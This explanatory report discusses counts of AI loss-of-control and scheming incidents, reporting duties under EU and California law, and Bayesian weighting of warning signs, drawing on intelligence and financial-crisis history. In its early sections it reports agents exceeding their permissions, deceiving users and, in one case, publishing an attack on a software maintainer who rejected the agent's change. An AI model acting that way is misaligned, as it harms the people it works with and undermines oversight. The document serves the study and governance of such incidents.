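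A post had to score at least 5 to count as an incident. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot that clearly shows misaligned or covert behaviour, and an innocent explanation has to be less plausible than a sinister one. A post can still score 5 if the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the source is somewhat doubtful. A post that makes a claim without evidence scores 2, and one that an ordinary error would explain equally well scores 3. Of the posts scored, 895 reached 5 or more. Shaffer Shane and colleagues merged posts about the same event and removed experiments, which left 698 incidents.

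Few of these were scheming in the full sense. The count includes "scheming-related" behaviour, so a system could qualify by openly disobeying an instruction. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 would have reduced the total to 182. In the highest-scoring incident, Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer of a widely used software library, rejected an agent's proposed change, and the agent responded by publishing a blog post that attacked him.

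The scoring appears fairly consistent. Two experts rated 52 posts, and their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts' combined ratings at 0.77, which suggests that it applies the rule much as people would. But neither the model nor the experts could tell from a screenshot whether the event had happened as the user described it.

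This method may miss some indicators. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no case of a model deliberately underperforming on a test or feigning good behaviour in training, since these behaviours occur only in tests and training. They also found it hard to distinguish scheming from incompetence. An agent that deletes the wrong files may be pursuing its own objective or may have misunderstood the request. The most damaging incidents in the collection were often ambiguous in this way.

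### What a count can show without a denominator

The study found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. Posts that passed the first screen rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, so more complaints about AI don't fully explain the increase. Credible incidents rose from about 0.2% to 0.6% of the posts that passed the first screen.

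This still doesn't show whether AI systems were becoming more likely to misbehave, because a raw count also rises when people use the systems more or report misbehavior more readily. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had no figure for the denominator, the number of interactions in which a system could have misbehaved. Several companies released more capable agents during those five months, so use probably grew quickly. The growth factors below are invented, but chosen so that the three in each row multiply to 4.9.

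| Growth in use | Growth in the share that people report | Change in incidents per use |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.9 times as many |
| 2-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.4 times as many |
| 3-fold | 1.7-fold | Almost unchanged |
| 5-fold | 1.7-fold | Down by about 40% |

All four rows fit the Observatory's data. The 1.7-fold rise in posts is only a rough guide to reporting habits, because posts also increase when more people use agents or when more goes wrong. Users may also have learned to attach better evidence, which would raise the share of posts that score 5 even if the agents' behaviour stayed the same.

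A count without a denominator can still show that something happens. The study's several hundred documented cases from ordinary use are good evidence that models deceive people outside contrived experiments. The count can also reveal new kinds of misbehaviour and sudden jumps that deserve investigation. If few of the cases are fakes or misreadings, the count is probably a lower bound on the number of real incidents, because many users never notice a problem or cannot post about their employer's systems.

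Even with denominators, incident counts are hard to compare when the test conditions differ. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500, while AISI's ten out of 122 are about one in twelve, a rate almost 2,000 times higher. AISI was running a hard cybersecurity task with the internet open and some filters off, whereas Anthropic's total covers a very large body of evaluations. Each rate describes only the conditions in which it was measured, and neither is the rate in ordinary use.

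### The July figures and the news

In August 2026 newspapers reported that the Observatory's incidents had almost doubled in a month. Știrile ProTV, a Romanian news service that relayed the story from *The Guardian*, gives more than 300 for July. *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, an anonymous online summary and so a weaker source, gives 306, up 93.67% from the month before, which implies 158 for June. If people had reported incidents independently and at an unchanged rate, two such months would typically differ by about 22, so chance does not explain the gap of 148.

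However, July's daily rate was about the same as in the last month of the original study. That month had 319 incidents, or 10.0 a day, and July had 306, or 9.9 a day. Unless the Observatory changed its method in between, incidents returned in July to their late-winter level after a quiet June. "Doubled in a month" is accurate, but it suggests a steep climb that the longer series does not support.

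News coverage may also have raised the July count. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were involved. Users who had just read about agents out of control would have been quicker to notice odd behaviour in their own agents and more likely to post about it. The Observatory could test this by comparing daily counts before and after July 16, or by checking whether the extra posts came from people who had never reported an incident before. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the year's cases, so the figures also depend heavily on one profession's reporting habits.

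Even the running total is uncertain. Eastern Eye reports more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, while *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* says the Observatory had tracked 1,664 in total by August, presumably including the cases from 2025.

News coverage of one incident count can be recorded as an incident in another. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds AI incidents in the press. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) lists the news about the Observatory's July figures as an AI incident, so more than 300 events in the Observatory's collection became a single event in the OECD's. The monitor's AI-generated explanation refers to injury to persons through cyberattacks. This probably comes from a passage about the UK tests in the same news story, although AISI had found no resulting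 harm. Adding the two collections together would count some events twice and miss others.

The AI Incident Database also relies on the press. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 148 new entries for May to July 2026, 47% more than the 101 for August to October 2025. The earlier figure is based on the entry numbers in Atherton (2025), who adds that some of those events had come to light late or had waited to be processed. The increase therefore reflects the editors' work as well as the number of incidents. The database covers every kind of AI harm, yet its three-month total is less than half of what the Observatory found in July alone. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest this is because cases of an agent quietly exceeding its permissions are technical, rarely injure anyone and make poor news stories.

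### Deciding which incidents to escalate

Someone also has to decide which incidents deserve a response. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention, borrowing from public health, finance and nuclear safety. Assessors work through them in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
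2. Does an existing rule exclude it, as some rules exclude military uses?
3. Is it one of a few kinds that call for immediate escalation, such as the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control?
4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents, so that assessors should judge them together?
5. What harm has it done, and how severe is it?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
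7. Has it done permanent damage that spreads across borders?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

The outcome is to escalate the incident, discard it or issue an alert. The third criterion follows the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox, without waiting to see how many people fall ill.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. They escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. One of the alerts was for the agent that attacked a software maintainer, apparently the same event to which the Observatory gave its only score of 8. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events in which the AI's role was clear. They worked less well on harm that accumulates from many small cases, such as the sexual deepfakes that users of the chatbot Grok produced at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour.

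The deepfake case also shows a flaw in the scheme. Gomez and colleagues report that grouping the images allowed the case to pass the severity test, which requires a score of 4 out of 5. But they also report that the case scored only 3 in each category of harm, and that the scheme cannot combine categories. The assessors must therefore have escalated it because they felt the harm was severe. Since the same people wrote the criteria, applied them and judged the results, the exercise is better at finding gaps in the scheme than at measuring its accuracy.

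Their most useful proposal is to escalate ongoing harms when the rate changes abnormally. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A rule that escalates whenever such signs exist would trigger constantly, and one that waits for a distinct event would never trigger. Banks face a similar problem with fraud, which they monitor against a normal level and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance.

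The same approach could make IST's seven indicators useful, since a sign that is always present can still become more frequent. But it needs a lot of data. Suppose agents normally exceed their permissions 40 times per million tasks, and the tolerance is 60. A company that runs 10 million tasks a week expects about 400 events, give or take 20, so 600 in a week would be clear evidence of an increase. A company that runs 100,000 tasks a week expects four, give or take two, and would reach or exceed the tolerance of six in about one week in five by chance. Only large developers have enough interactions to set such a baseline, and Gomez and colleagues point out that these developers also have the least incentive to report what they find.

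Developers' own monitoring is also incomplete. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The paper also finds no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses in AI, although aviation has long investigated them.

### Reporting duties in the EU and California

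Legislators have written narrower definitions than researchers have. The EU's AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident", defined as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The reporting deadline is 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also commits companies that sign it to report incidents, and lists loss of control as one of four areas of high risk.

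California's law, SB 53, applies to developers of the most advanced models. It requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. There are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if it results in death or bodily injury;
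- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

New York has adopted the same definition. Only the fourth kind can be reported before anyone is harmed, so only it could work as an early warning. According to Gomez and colleagues, the law's thresholds for catastrophic risk are more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property losses, both of which are lagging indicators.

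The UK case, which IST considered the most concerning of the summer, fits these schemes badly.

| Scheme | Would the UK case count? |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes, because it includes near harm |
| OECD definition | Probably not, because it requires actual harm |
| Loss of Control Observatory | No, because it excludes tests |
| EU "serious incident" | Probably not, because AISI found no resulting harm |
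| California "critical safety incident" | Probably not, because nobody was hurt and the agent deceived a software maintainer, not its developer |

AISI published its account anyway. Under the law as of April 2026, a company that found the same behaviour in its own tests could probably have kept it private in both places.

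## How much each sign should count

The warning levels for AI incidents rely partly on counting indicators (three or more in one case point to Level 4), which gives each one the same weight. Under Bayes' rule, a sign's weight depends on its likelihood ratio, not on how alarming it looks. Suppose fire engines visit the plant in the earlier example in 22% of the years that end in catastrophic failure and in 20% of other years. The visits are easy to notice, but their likelihood ratio is only 1.1. A supplier's change to a catalyst, like the one before the Moerdijk explosion, attracts much less attention. If an untested change of this kind occurs in 10% of the years that end in failure and 1% of other years, its likelihood ratio is 10.

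### Adding instead of multiplying

The likelihood ratios of independent signs multiply, and logarithms turn that multiplication into addition:

log(odds after) = log(odds before) + log(first ratio) + log(second ratio) + …

With logarithms to base 2, one point doubles the odds of failure and minus one point halves them. The plant's base rate of 1 in 1,000 gives odds of 1/999, or about −10 points, so about ten points of evidence would raise the chance of failure to 50%. The table below extends the example to ten signs, using invented figures.

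| Sign | In failure years | In other years | Ratio | Points if present | Points if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested change of material | 10% | 1% | 10 | +3.3 | −0.1 |
| Safety alarm switched off | 60% | 10% | 6 | +2.6 | −1.2 |
| Relief valve fails a test | 40% | 10% | 4 | +2.0 | −0.6 |
| Maintenance overdue | 30% | 10% | 3 | +1.6 | −0.4 |
| Inspection finds faults | 60% | 20% | 3 | +1.6 | −1.0 |
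| Spills rising | 50% | 25% | 2 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Sensors disagree | 40% | 20% | 2 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| High staff turnover | 45% | 30% | 1.5 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Fire engines called out | 22% | 20% | 1.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Safety waivers open | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | +0.1 | −3.3 |

A disabled alarm, overdue maintenance and a clean inspection add up to 2.6 + 1.6 − 1.0 = 3.2 points. That raises the plant's score from −10 to −6.8, which is a 0.9% probability of failure, the same result as multiplication gave. If all ten signs were present and independent, they would add 13.9 points and raise the probability to 94%.

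The last column is easy to neglect. A year without any open waivers would be the most reassuring event on the list.

At each of two plants, managers have so far checked only three of the ten signs and found all three present. At the first, the alarm is off, a relief valve has failed its test and a supplier has changed a material. At the second, staff turnover is high, fire engines have visited and waivers are open. Both plants have a count of three, but the first scores 7.9 points and has about a 19% probability of failure, while the second scores 0.9 points and has a probability of about 0.2%.

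### Asking experts for the weights

In the early 1960s the National Indications Center, the American office responsible for warning of an attack by the Soviet Union or its allies, had a list of 123 indicators but no explicit weights for them. Ramsey and Boerner, in *A Study in Indications Methodology*, describe an attempt to supply some. They chose 28 of the 123 that they considered important and representative: six of the list's 28 indicators on intercontinental strike forces, 13 of its 62 on general military activity, and nine of its 33 on civilian life.

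They also wrote down seven hypotheses about what the Soviet bloc might be doing:

1. a premeditated surprise attack;
2. a pre-emptive attack;
3. escalation from limited to general war;
4. limited war;
5. guerrilla warfare;
6. a diplomatic crisis with no military intent;
7. military suppression of an internal conflict.

Five people who knew the warning problem well then independently rated every indicator against every hypothesis. A rating of +2 meant the indicator strongly supported the hypothesis, 0 meant it had no influence, and −2 meant it counted strongly against the hypothesis. Each judge made 196 ratings.

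An indicator is useful to the extent that its ratings differ under rival hypotheses, so a high rating alone is not enough, as with Patton's subway closures. The difference between ratings is only roughly like the points in the plant example, because nobody defined how much more probable a sign had to be to earn a +2 instead of a +1.

The judges agreed closely on many indicators. Some disagreement came from temperament, since one judge might avoid extreme ratings while another, leaning the same way, used them freely. On other indicators the judges agreed little or not at all, so the researchers asked them for their reasons. Some differences of opinion were fundamental and remained after the discussion. Others arose because the judges had understood the hypotheses differently, and much of this discrepancy disappeared when they rated the indicators again after the researchers had clarified the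 wording.

The experiment's most useful result was probably the finding that two analysts who disagree about whether a sign suggests "limited war" may agree about the sign but define limited war differently. Ramsey and Boerner therefore defined each hypothesis by seven components: surprise, the area attacked, the attacker, the forces, the weapons, the targets, and any diplomatic or economic measures. These components could be combined into several hundred thousand hypotheses, of which they thought fewer than fifty were plausible.

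The statistical analysis used a still shorter list of eight indicators and averaged the five judges' ratings, giving each hypothesis a profile of eight numbers. Limited war and guerrilla warfare had the most similar profiles, while the three hypotheses that involved general war each looked distinct. An IBM 709 computer combined the eight ratings into eight new dimensions, chosen so that a few of them would capture most of the differences between the profiles. The largest captured 52% of the information and the next 24%, so a two-dimensional chart could show 76%. On that chart the three smaller conflicts formed a cluster, with the diplomatic crisis not far away. Wider submarine operations, new code systems and a sudden softening of propaganda most strongly separated general war from the rest.

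The 76% measures how compactly two dimensions summarise what five judges believed, not how often those beliefs proved correct. A method that extracts the largest dimensions will produce some fairly large ones from almost any set of ratings. Ramsey and Boerner never compared the weights with what happened before real attacks. They had the judges rate each indicator alone, although analysts usually interpret signs in combination. They did not specify the international situation, so the judges had to imagine it. They also took no account of how likely each indicator was to occur or be detected.

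A reader named Quibble soon found another problem. The chart seemed to associate a stand-down of the tactical air force, in which aircraft stop flying for maintenance, with limited war, and the researchers had explained that such a war would use tactical aircraft. In *Study in Indications Methodology*, Quibble pointed out that the judges had rated the stand-down as evidence against limited war. He suspected that the difference was about timing, since aircraft under maintenance are unavailable at first but readier afterwards. In their reply, Ramsey and Boerner conceded this mistake and two more like it, but defended their main conclusion that the profiles could distinguish hypotheses. The episode shows how readily an expert can explain the opposite of the actual result. Written weights helped here, because Quibble could catch the error only by checking the explanation against the numbers.

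### The CIA tries Bayes' rule

The judges at the Indications Center rated how well a sign supported a hypothesis. In the summer of 1967 the CIA began asking for likelihood ratios instead. Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* explains the appeal with experiments at the University of Michigan, in which students drew poker chips from a box that held either 60% or 40% red chips. Each red chip multiplies by 1.5 the odds that the box is mostly red, and each blue chip divides them by 1.5, so 12 reds and 8 blues justify odds of about 5 to 1. The students adjusted their estimates in the right direction but not far enough.

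The students did the same with invented reports about a possible war. When the likelihood ratios they had assigned implied odds of 19 to 1 for war, their direct estimates were typically about 2 to 1. When the ratios implied 19 to 1 for peace, their estimates were about 6 to 1. If analysts behave like these students, they should judge each sign separately and calculate the combined odds from those judgments.

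The CIA's first completed trial replayed the months before the Cuban missile crisis. Its starting odds, for January 1962, were 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union shipping strategic missiles to Cuba. With the evidence available at the time, the odds shortened to 3 to 1 against by mid-September and to even by the end of the first week of October. American analysts had also judged the shipment unlikely in their published September estimate, but the trial showed that the odds were moving quickly.

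The individual weights were small. For example, the analysts treated signs of friction between Havana and Moscow as slightly reassuring, with a ratio of 1 to 1.2. They gave a ratio of 1.5 to 1 to a Cuban's remark that in September his country would become the "buckle" in a belt of bases, but they thought the reports of it only 50% likely to be accurate. Zlotnick allowed for doubtful reports by raising the likelihood ratio to the power of the reliability. On the logarithmic scale, this multiplies the points by the reliability, so the remark fell from 0.6 points to 0.3.

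This rule works well for weak evidence but badly for strong evidence. The near-conclusive sign in the first section had a ratio of 5,000 and raised the probability of failure from 0.1% to 83%. If a report of that sign has an even chance of being true, and a false report is no evidence either way, the probability should be about 42%, halfway between those two figures, but the power rule gives 7%.

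The Cuban trial also showed that the result depended on the starting odds. Analysts had to merge many reports into a few units of evidence to avoid counting the same event several times, and a few units could not outweigh a poor initial guess. Zlotnick suggested that an analyst might do best to report only how far the evidence had moved the odds. By October it had moved them tenfold, whatever the starting point. Someone who began at 100 to 1 against would have ended at 10 to 1 against. The trial is weak evidence that the method would have helped in 1962, because people assigned the weights in 1967, when they knew about the missiles.

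To avoid hindsight, the agency also tested the method on a crisis in progress. Fisk reports in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* that on August 30, 1969, six senior analysts from six offices estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would attack China during September. Five gave probabilities between 20% and 40%, and the sixth, Analyst B, gave 85%. Each week the analysts listed the events that had influenced them, such as the absence of any call-up of Soviet reservists, and the organisers merged the lists. Every analyst then estimated how probable each event would be if an attack were coming and if it were not. The organisers used Bayes' rule to turn each analyst's answers into a second estimate of the probability of an attack, which they compared with the analyst's direct estimate.

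No attack came, so in retrospect the calculated probability looked better than the direct estimate for the five analysts for whom it had been lower, and worse for Analyst B, for whom it had been higher. A single month of peace cannot show which method is better, since any procedure that lowered the estimates would have looked better. Fisk put more stress on the record that the exercise left. Before the experiment, the analysts could only accuse each other of ignoring facts. The record showed that Analyst B had treated a visit to Peking by the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, as irrelevant, while Analyst E regarded it as a strong sign that there would be no war.

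Later trials had the same limitation. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* covers three series of reports from the mid-1970s, on a North Vietnamese offensive, a Sino-Soviet war and an Arab-Israeli war. None of the predicted hostilities occurred during the periods studied. The calculations moved towards "no war" sooner than the analysts' intuition did, but Schweitzer accepted that nobody could know their predictive value until a war broke out. Zlotnick's later paper, *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, explains that this limitation is hard to avoid because things usually stay as they are and an agency can't tell in advance which cases will surprise it.

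People can also be confused about whether some evidence should raise or lower the odds. In 1962, President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting strategic missiles in Cuba. An analyst might raise the odds that missiles were coming, because Kennedy was more likely to give the warning if they were, or lower them, because the warning was meant to deter the shipment. For evidence that may influence the opponent, Zlotnick recommended asking instead what the odds would be now if they had been even before the event. The answer is the likelihood ratio.

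### Learning the weights from past crises

When there are enough past cases, analysts can count how often a sign appeared instead of relying on guesses. Schweitzer's example is identifying military units from photographs. An analyst might guess that a group of ten tanks would be visible in 90% of motorised rifle battalions and 10% of infantry units. The agency later supplemented such guesses with a study of known units.

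Financial crises are rare, but there have been dozens of them. In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (1998), Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart proposed monitoring monthly economic figures and treating any that passed a threshold as a signal that a currency crisis might follow within 24 months. They scored each indicator by its noise-to-signal ratio, which is the share of calm months in which it gave a signal divided by the share of pre-crisis months in which it did. The inverse of this ratio is the likelihood ratio.

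Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, recalculated the ratios for 23 countries from 1970 to April 1995. The table shows some of these ratios converted into likelihood ratios and points.

| Indicator | Noise-to-signal ratio | Likelihood ratio | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate far from its trend | 0.25 | 4.0 | +2.0 |
| Growth of money supply relative to reserves | 0.39 | 2.6 | +1.4 |
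| Change in international reserves | 0.44 | 2.3 | +1.2 |
| Export growth | 0.60 | 1.7 | +0.7 |
| Growth of domestic credit relative to GDP | 0.78 | 1.3 | +0.4 |
| Prices of exports relative to imports | 0.93 | 1.1 | +0.1 |
| Share prices | 1.59 | 0.6 | −0.7 |

In these data, share prices gave signals more often in calm periods than before crises. Only eight of the original 15 indicators were informative. Kaminsky and her colleagues, using different countries and years, had found four more to be informative, so the weights were still uncertain even with a record of about 70 crises.

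Kaminsky (1998), in *Currency and Banking Crises*, tested four ways of combining signals into a composite indicator, using 76 currency crises and 26 banking crises in 20 countries. The best one weighted each signal by the inverse of its noise-to-signal ratio and added the results. That inverse is a likelihood ratio, which Bayes' rule would multiply, or add as a logarithm. Adding the ratios themselves gives weak signs more weight than Bayes' rule would. Signals from export prices, domestic credit and real interest rates have ratios of about 1.1, 1.3 and 1.3, which add up to 3.7, almost as much as the exchange rate's 4.0. Multiplied, they raise the odds of a crisis only 1.8 times. Kaminsky then estimated the probability of a crisis from how often each value of the composite had preceded one, which corrects the composite's scale but not how it ranks combinations of signals.

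Berg and Pattillo asked how well this system would have warned of the Asian crisis of 1997. They set the weights using the earlier data and tested them on May 1995 to December 1997. An alarm set to sound whenever the estimated probability of a crisis exceeded 25% would have sounded in 25% of the months that preceded a crisis. A crisis would have followed 37% of alarms, compared with 24% of months without an alarm. The underlying counts give the alarm a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, or 0.7 points. The composite was therefore no more informative on the new data than export growth alone had seemed on the earlier data.

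The forecasts were still better than guesses, and they ranked countries by the severity of their crises with some success. The other two models that Berg and Pattillo tested were not useful for forecasting. Edison's *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* found that an extended version of the signal method anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 but had several weaknesses.

The drop could have several causes. Someone who searches a few dozen crises for predictors will find some that fit by luck. The next crisis may also have different causes. Many people blamed the Asian crisis, for example, on weak bank supervision, which monthly statistics do not record. Berg and Pattillo add that governments tend to guard against whatever caused the previous crisis, so the most obvious indicators may lose their value. A plant operator with two or three accidents to study would face the same problems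 with far less data.

### Giving every sign the same weight

The American psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that the choice of weights often makes little difference. He thought people are good at choosing what to look at and at knowing whether each sign suggests more or less risk, but bad at combining the signs in their heads. A simple sum with equal weights can therefore beat an expert's overall impression. It can also rival weights fitted to past cases when those cases are few, because fitted weights partly reflect chance.

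A calculation supports him within limits. Suppose ten signs are independent and equally common, and five of them should count twice as much as the other five. A plain count then has a correlation of 0.95 with the ideal score, so the two would put most situations in nearly the same order. But if one sign should count ten times as much as each of the other nine, the correlation falls to 0.58. Equal weights are therefore reasonable for a list of moderately informative signs that all point in a known direction, but poor for one that mixes a near-conclusive sign, such as the burning of diplomatic codes, with things that happen every week.

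The case for counting signs instead of weighting them is stronger when data are scarce. Suppose engineers have records of only ten failures, and the alarm was switched off before six of them and maintenance was overdue before three. Even if the engineers know exactly how common both signs are in normal years, a margin of one standard error puts the likelihood ratio between about 4.5 and 7.5 for the alarm and between about 1.6 and 4.5 for maintenance. They would have only weak evidence that the alarm deserved more weight. Kaminsky's weights based on past performance did better than her alternatives, but she had data on 102 crises.

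The two plants with three signs each show that, before counting signs, an analyst has to remove those with likelihood ratios close to 1, such as fire engines and open waivers, and treat any near-conclusive sign separately. This requires only a rough idea of the ratios. In the plant example, four of the eight remaining signs have ratios between 3 and 6, and ten failures are too few to tell those ratios apart reliably.

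### Do structured methods improve analysts' judgment?

Intelligence agencies now teach a method that looks much like Ramsey and Boerner's grid, called the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Analysts put hypotheses in columns and evidence in rows, and rate how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, from −2 to +2. They add up only the negative ratings and prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. If one hypothesis has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, ACH favours the second, although the first has far more support. Bayes' rule counts evidence for a hypothesis as well as evidence against it.

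In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half had just been trained in the method and had to use it, while the others worked however they liked. All of them had to judge which of four fictional tribes a detained man belonged to. They were given each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe. For instance, 90% of people in the two largest tribes were under 40, compared with 10% in the others. With the characteristics treated as independent, Bayes' rule gave probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31% for the four tribes, in the same order.

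The analysts who used ACH missed these figures by 26 percentage points on average and the others missed by 21, a difference that could be due to chance. Random answers would have missed by 33. Both groups gave the four tribes probabilities that added up to far more than 100%, averaging 177% with ACH and 154% without it.

But ACH did help analysts judge how useful each characteristic was. Mandel and colleagues compared everyone's judgments with a mathematical measure of usefulness, and the correlation was 0.68 for those who used ACH and 0.17 for the rest. The analysts who used ACH seem to have learned from filling in the grid which evidence separated the tribes, but they did not use that knowledge to estimate probabilities better. This fits the Michigan experiments, where students also judged single items better than they combined them.

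Simple arithmetic on the analysts' answers helped more than the training did. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% cut the average error by 35%, and averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%. Some of this reduction is less impressive than it sounds, because averaging random answers reduced their error by a comparable amount. However, averaging also improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes, which it could not do for random answers. Most of the reduction in error came from combining the answers of only two or three people. Mandel and colleagues also tried giving more weight to analysts whose probabilities were more consistent, but this worked slightly worse than weighting everyone equally.

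The experiment was a fair test of probability judgment, but it was artificial because it gave analysts the frequencies that real warning staff have to guess. Most participants also had little experience. Dhami and colleagues (2019) point out that ACH can depart from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses are much more probable than others at the outset. Warning of rare failures is such a case. They also note that little research has tested ACH, even though agencies use it widely.

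General training in probability has a better record. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11% over no training in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. Participants in those tournaments could check the outcomes and learn from their mistakes, but people watching for a failure that has never happened get no such feedback.

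### The objection of false precision

Many practitioners dislike numerical weights because a number looks more exact than the judgment behind it. In January 1976 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency began printing percentages beside some of its judgments. Most of the 128 readers who answered a survey liked them, but several analysts warned that percentages could suggest "a degree of precision not justified by the data at hand" (Marchio 2014, *If the Weatherman Can*). The practice faded within a few years, and Marchio thinks the main reason was that the officials who had pushed for it left.

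The objection is stronger where no failure has occurred, as with the loss of control of an AI system, because nobody can check the likelihood ratios against outcomes. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain can check how often it rains on days with that forecast. Numbers can also hide bias. Schweitzer found that a few analysts adjusted their ratings to get the result they wanted, and the organisers largely stopped this by removing names from the calculated charts.

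Zlotnick replied that analysts disagree about the value of evidence under any method, and that leaving the disagreement unstated does not make it less serious. An analyst who leaves a sign out of a report gives it a weight of zero, and one who puts it in the first paragraph gives it a large weight, though a reader cannot tell how large or why. Using words instead of numbers therefore does not avoid the problem. But that is no reason to trust a particular number, and a manager who reads "19%" may well trust it too much.

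Zlotnick earlier proposed running the calculation several times with different weights. If the experts think the three ratios for the plant with the disabled alarm, the failed valve and the untested change of material could be as low as 3, 2 and 3 or as high as 12, 8 and 30, its probability of failure could be anywhere from 1.8% to 74%. Reporting only the central figure of 19% would be falsely precise. But even the lowest estimate is higher than the second plant's probability of failure, which would be only 1.4% if all three of its ratios were twice as high as the experts believe. The managers therefore have good reason to inspect the first plant before the second, even though they can't say how dangerous it is.

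The denominator of a likelihood ratio, which is how often a sign appears when no failure follows, can be measured during ordinary operation. A sign can precede at most 100% of failures, so this measurement sets an upper limit on the ratio. A sign present in half of all normal years can have a ratio of at most 2, and one present in 10% of them can have a ratio of at most 10, regardless of expert opinion. These limits hold only if future normal years resemble the recorded ones. An AI developer could calculate them now by measuring how often its agents show each sign in everyday use.

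## Combining signs and deciding when to raise the alarm

Once each sign has a weight, the plant's managers still have to combine the signs and decide what total justifies an alarm. The arithmetic is simplest when every sign counts equally. Suppose the managers watch for ten independent signs. Like the disabled alarm, each is present in 60% of the years that end in catastrophic failure and in 10% of other years. The base rate is still 1 in 1,000 per year.

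A sign that is present multiplies the odds of failure by 6. A sign that is absent multiplies them by 0.40 / 0.90, or 4/9. If the managers check all ten and find k of them present, the odds of failure are

1/999 × 6^k × (4/9)^(10 − k).

| Signs present | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.07% |
| 4 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 6 | 65% |
| 7 | 96% |

Three signs leave the probability of failure below the base rate of 0.1%, because the absence of the other seven outweighs them. A year that ends in failure has six signs on average and a normal year has one, so a count of three is slightly more typical of a normal year. The probability then rises steeply, because each further sign replaces an absence and so multiplies the odds by 13.5.

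The formula covers only signs that somebody has checked. If the managers have checked for only three signs and found all three, there are no absent signs to lower the probability, so it is 18% instead of 0.07%. A checklist that uses the same empty box for "absent" and "not checked" hides this difference, which can affect the probability more than any single sign.

### When ten signs amount to two

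The steep climb depends on the signs being independent. Suppose instead that they fall into two groups of five, and that the signs within a group always appear together. Five might follow from a cut in the maintenance budget, for instance, and the other five from a shortage of experienced operators. Each group is present in 60% of failure years and 10% of other years, and the two groups are independent of each other. A manager who finds all ten signs then has only two pieces of evidence, and the odds of failure are

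1/999 × 6 × 6 = 36/999,

or a probability of about 3.5%. Multiplying all ten ratios would have given more than 99.99%.

Signs with a common cause seldom coincide perfectly, so the manager needs to know how informative the second sign is once the first has appeared. Suppose that, when the first sign is present, the second is also present in 80% of failure years and 55% of normal years. The second sign's ratio is only 0.80 / 0.55, or about 1.5. The pair multiplies the odds of failure by about 9, whereas two independent signs would multiply them by 36.

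Reports can also share a source. In November 1983 NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, in which its commanders rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Many books say that Soviet leaders thought the exercise was cover for a real attack and came close to striking first. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, finds that most of the evidence for this comes from four publications that appeared between 1988 and 1995. All four rest on the recollections of Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. If his account has a likelihood ratio of 4, the four publications together also have a ratio of 4, whereas four independent witnesses of the same quality would have a combined ratio of 256.

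Circular reporting is harder to spot because the original source is no longer visible, and it can happen without anyone lying. For example, an embassy may pass a rumour to an allied intelligence service, which repeats it without naming the embassy. The embassy's own government then reads the ally's report as confirmation, although it contains no new information.

The most direct test for dependence uses records of normal operation. Two independent signs that each appear in 10% of normal years should coincide in 1% of them, or about 10 times in 1,000 plant-years, give or take three. The partly dependent pair above would coincide 55 times. Engineers can't run this test on years that end in failure because there are too few, so they have to ask whether a single decision or fault could produce both signs.

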